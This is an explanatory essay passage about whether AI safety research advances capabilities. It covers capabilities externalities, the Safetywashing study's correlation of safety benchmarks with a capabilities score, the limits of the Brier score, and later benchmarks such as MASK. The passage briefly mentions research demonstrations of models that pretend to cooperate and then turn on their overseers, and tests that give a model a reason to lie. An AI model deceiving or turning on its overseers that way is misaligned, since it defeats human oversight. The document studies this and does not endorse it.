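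At least one finding from safety research has plausibly helped capabilities work. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it. The designers of H3, an alternative to the transformer, used a test based on this behaviour to find out what their model was missing. They might have found the weakness some other way, so it is unclear how much time the earlier research saved them.

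Researchers who build examples of dangerous behaviour face the same difficulty. Christiano wanted a controlled demonstration of models that pretend to cooperate and then turn on their overseers. One reader objected that a realistic example would need some of the abilities of a truly dangerous system, so building it could advance capabilities.

In practice, researchers have mostly chosen to publish, at least for tools such as those for circuit tracing. This doesn't settle Soares's concern, because he was worried about a much deeper understanding than researchers had in 2023, and companies don't announce the results they keep private.

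### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a way to make the differential test more precise. They use "capabilities externalities" to mean increases in general capabilities that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. Their general capabilities include things such as accuracy on typical tasks and the ability to reason or plan.

Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer methods that improve a model's safety without also improving its capabilities, because greater capability has mixed effects. A smarter model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Suppose a model scores 50 out of 100 on both a safety test and a capability test. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer a method that raises the safety score to 70 and leaves the capability score unchanged over one that raises both scores to 70. A researcher who reports only safety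 would rate the two methods equally.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give preference training as an example of a safety goal with predictable side effects on capabilities. Users want better summaries, answers and code, so training a model to satisfy them tends to make it more capable. Truthfulness is also a mixed goal because it includes accuracy, an ordinary capability, as well as honesty and calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies). They suggest that safety researchers concentrate on honesty and calibration.

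Capabilities work can also improve safety. Pretraining makes models both more capable and more robust, meaning less likely to fail on unusual inputs. A better understanding of the world might help an AI agent avoid unintended damage.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how each method changes both a safety score and a capability score. Their example is anomaly detection, in which an image classifier must recognise pictures unlike those in its training data. More accurate classifiers are usually better at this, but some methods improve anomaly detection without changing accuracy much.

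Some researchers describe the aim as a better ratio of safety to capabilities. This ratio can't be calculated, because the two have no common units. A method that greatly improves safety could also increase capabilities enough to bring a dangerous system closer. The researchers' more cautious standard avoids both problems because it requires a safety improvement with almost no gain in capabilities.

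### Safetywashing and the correlation test

Some critics think companies mostly use the safety label for public relations. A commenter on *The case for stopping AI safety research* called "safety" a euphemism and summed up the complaint as "Alignment IS capabilities research".

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, make a more careful version of the charge. They use the title word for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. In their view, companies do this to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure, and researchers do it to win grants. People also tend to accept a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. Hendrycks and Mazeika were both on the team, which set out to replace such judgements with a measurement:

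1. The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most between models. This sum is a model's capabilities score. It captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in the results.
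4. They tested the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer.
5. They calculated how closely the models' ranking for safety matched their ranking for capabilities.

Mixtral 8x22B, for example, got a capabilities score of 4.85, while a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters got −7.56.

For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation. If no models are tied, it equals:

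1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capabilities and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 for safety. Two models' ranks differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. If the safety ranks were 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 instead, Σd² would be 26 and the correlation would be −30 per cent.

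The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. A safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is therefore hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40 per cent as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
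| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers | 62.1% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Copes with misleading changes to questions | 45.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
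| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists written tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks largely measure capabilities. Their list of safety benchmarks includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are directly relevant to trlX, since all three depend on which answers people like. A model that wins more preference comparisons may simply be more capable.

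The results also count against the topic test. ANLI, a language test built from examples that fooled older models, and the jailbreak tests both belong to research on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to deliberate attempts to make it fail. Yet ANLI has an 81.5 per cent correlation with capabilities, while all three jailbreak tests correlate negatively with them. Ren and colleagues argue that nobody could have reliably predicted this difference from verbal arguments about the field.

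Companies can also report the part of a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities. BBQ measures social bias with ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is that the text doesn't show who did something. It also includes questions whose answers are in the text, mainly for comparison. Scores on the ambiguous questions have a correlation of −37.3 per cent with capabilities, and scores on the others have a correlation of 76.8 per cent. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported scores on the unambiguous questions as a safety result.

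### What a correlation can't show

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds together a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. For a simple yes-or-no question, it works like this:

| | Confidence | Actually right | Calibration error | Accuracy term | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
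| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 90% | 95% | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but Model B gets a much better Brier score because it is right more often. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between Brier scores and accuracy, but 20.1 per cent between calibration error alone and accuracy.

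Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may work well for comparing ways of calibrating a single model. If accuracy stays the same, any change in the score must come from calibration. The score can still mislead in an advertisement that compares two companies' models, whose accuracy may differ. They want benchmarks that control for capabilities automatically, because researchers have often stopped doing so themselves once a test became popular.

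A correlation across models can't show what a particular project caused. The 26 models differ in size, data and safety training, and the companies with the most compute may also spend the most on safety, which could account for some of the correlation. A new method could also make one model much more honest without making it more capable, and the ranking of the other 25 would hardly change.

The sample is also small. If the 26 models were a random sample, a measured correlation of 40 per cent would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1 to 68 per cent. AdvGLUE++ and Discrim-Eval fall on opposite sides of the team's cutoff, but the data can't reliably distinguish them. Many of the models come from the same few families, which increases the uncertainty.

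More capable models do worse on WMDP, so Ren and colleagues don't think companies can use it for safetywashing. But WMDP scores correlate with capabilities almost as strongly as QuALITY scores do, in the opposite direction, so a developer could get an excellent score by releasing a model that knows very little.

A safety property can matter even if it improves with capabilities. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave such properties to future, larger models and work on problems that will remain. They would also count it as a success if a new technique made safety improve automatically with scale, which is close to what OpenAI says it wants. The advice is sensible if the improvement arrives in time, but past correlations don't guarantee that. The team recommends rechecking these correlations as training methods change.

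Later studies have better separated honesty from knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren and another team, tests honesty by first establishing what a model believes, then giving it a reason to lie. Larger models knew more but weren't more honest. This supports the earlier suggestion that honesty needs its own test, since TruthfulQA mostly measures knowledge.

Deep Ignorance comes closer to showing what a particular safety method does. It compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, testing both dangerous knowledge and general ability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Because the models were otherwise alike, the filtering probably caused the drop in dangerous knowledge.

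Researchers could test trlX the same way, by measuring one model's safety and capabilities before and after RLHF. This wouldn't show how many startups the free library had helped or how much investment those startups attracted, which are the kinds of effects Christiano and Habryka disagreed about.
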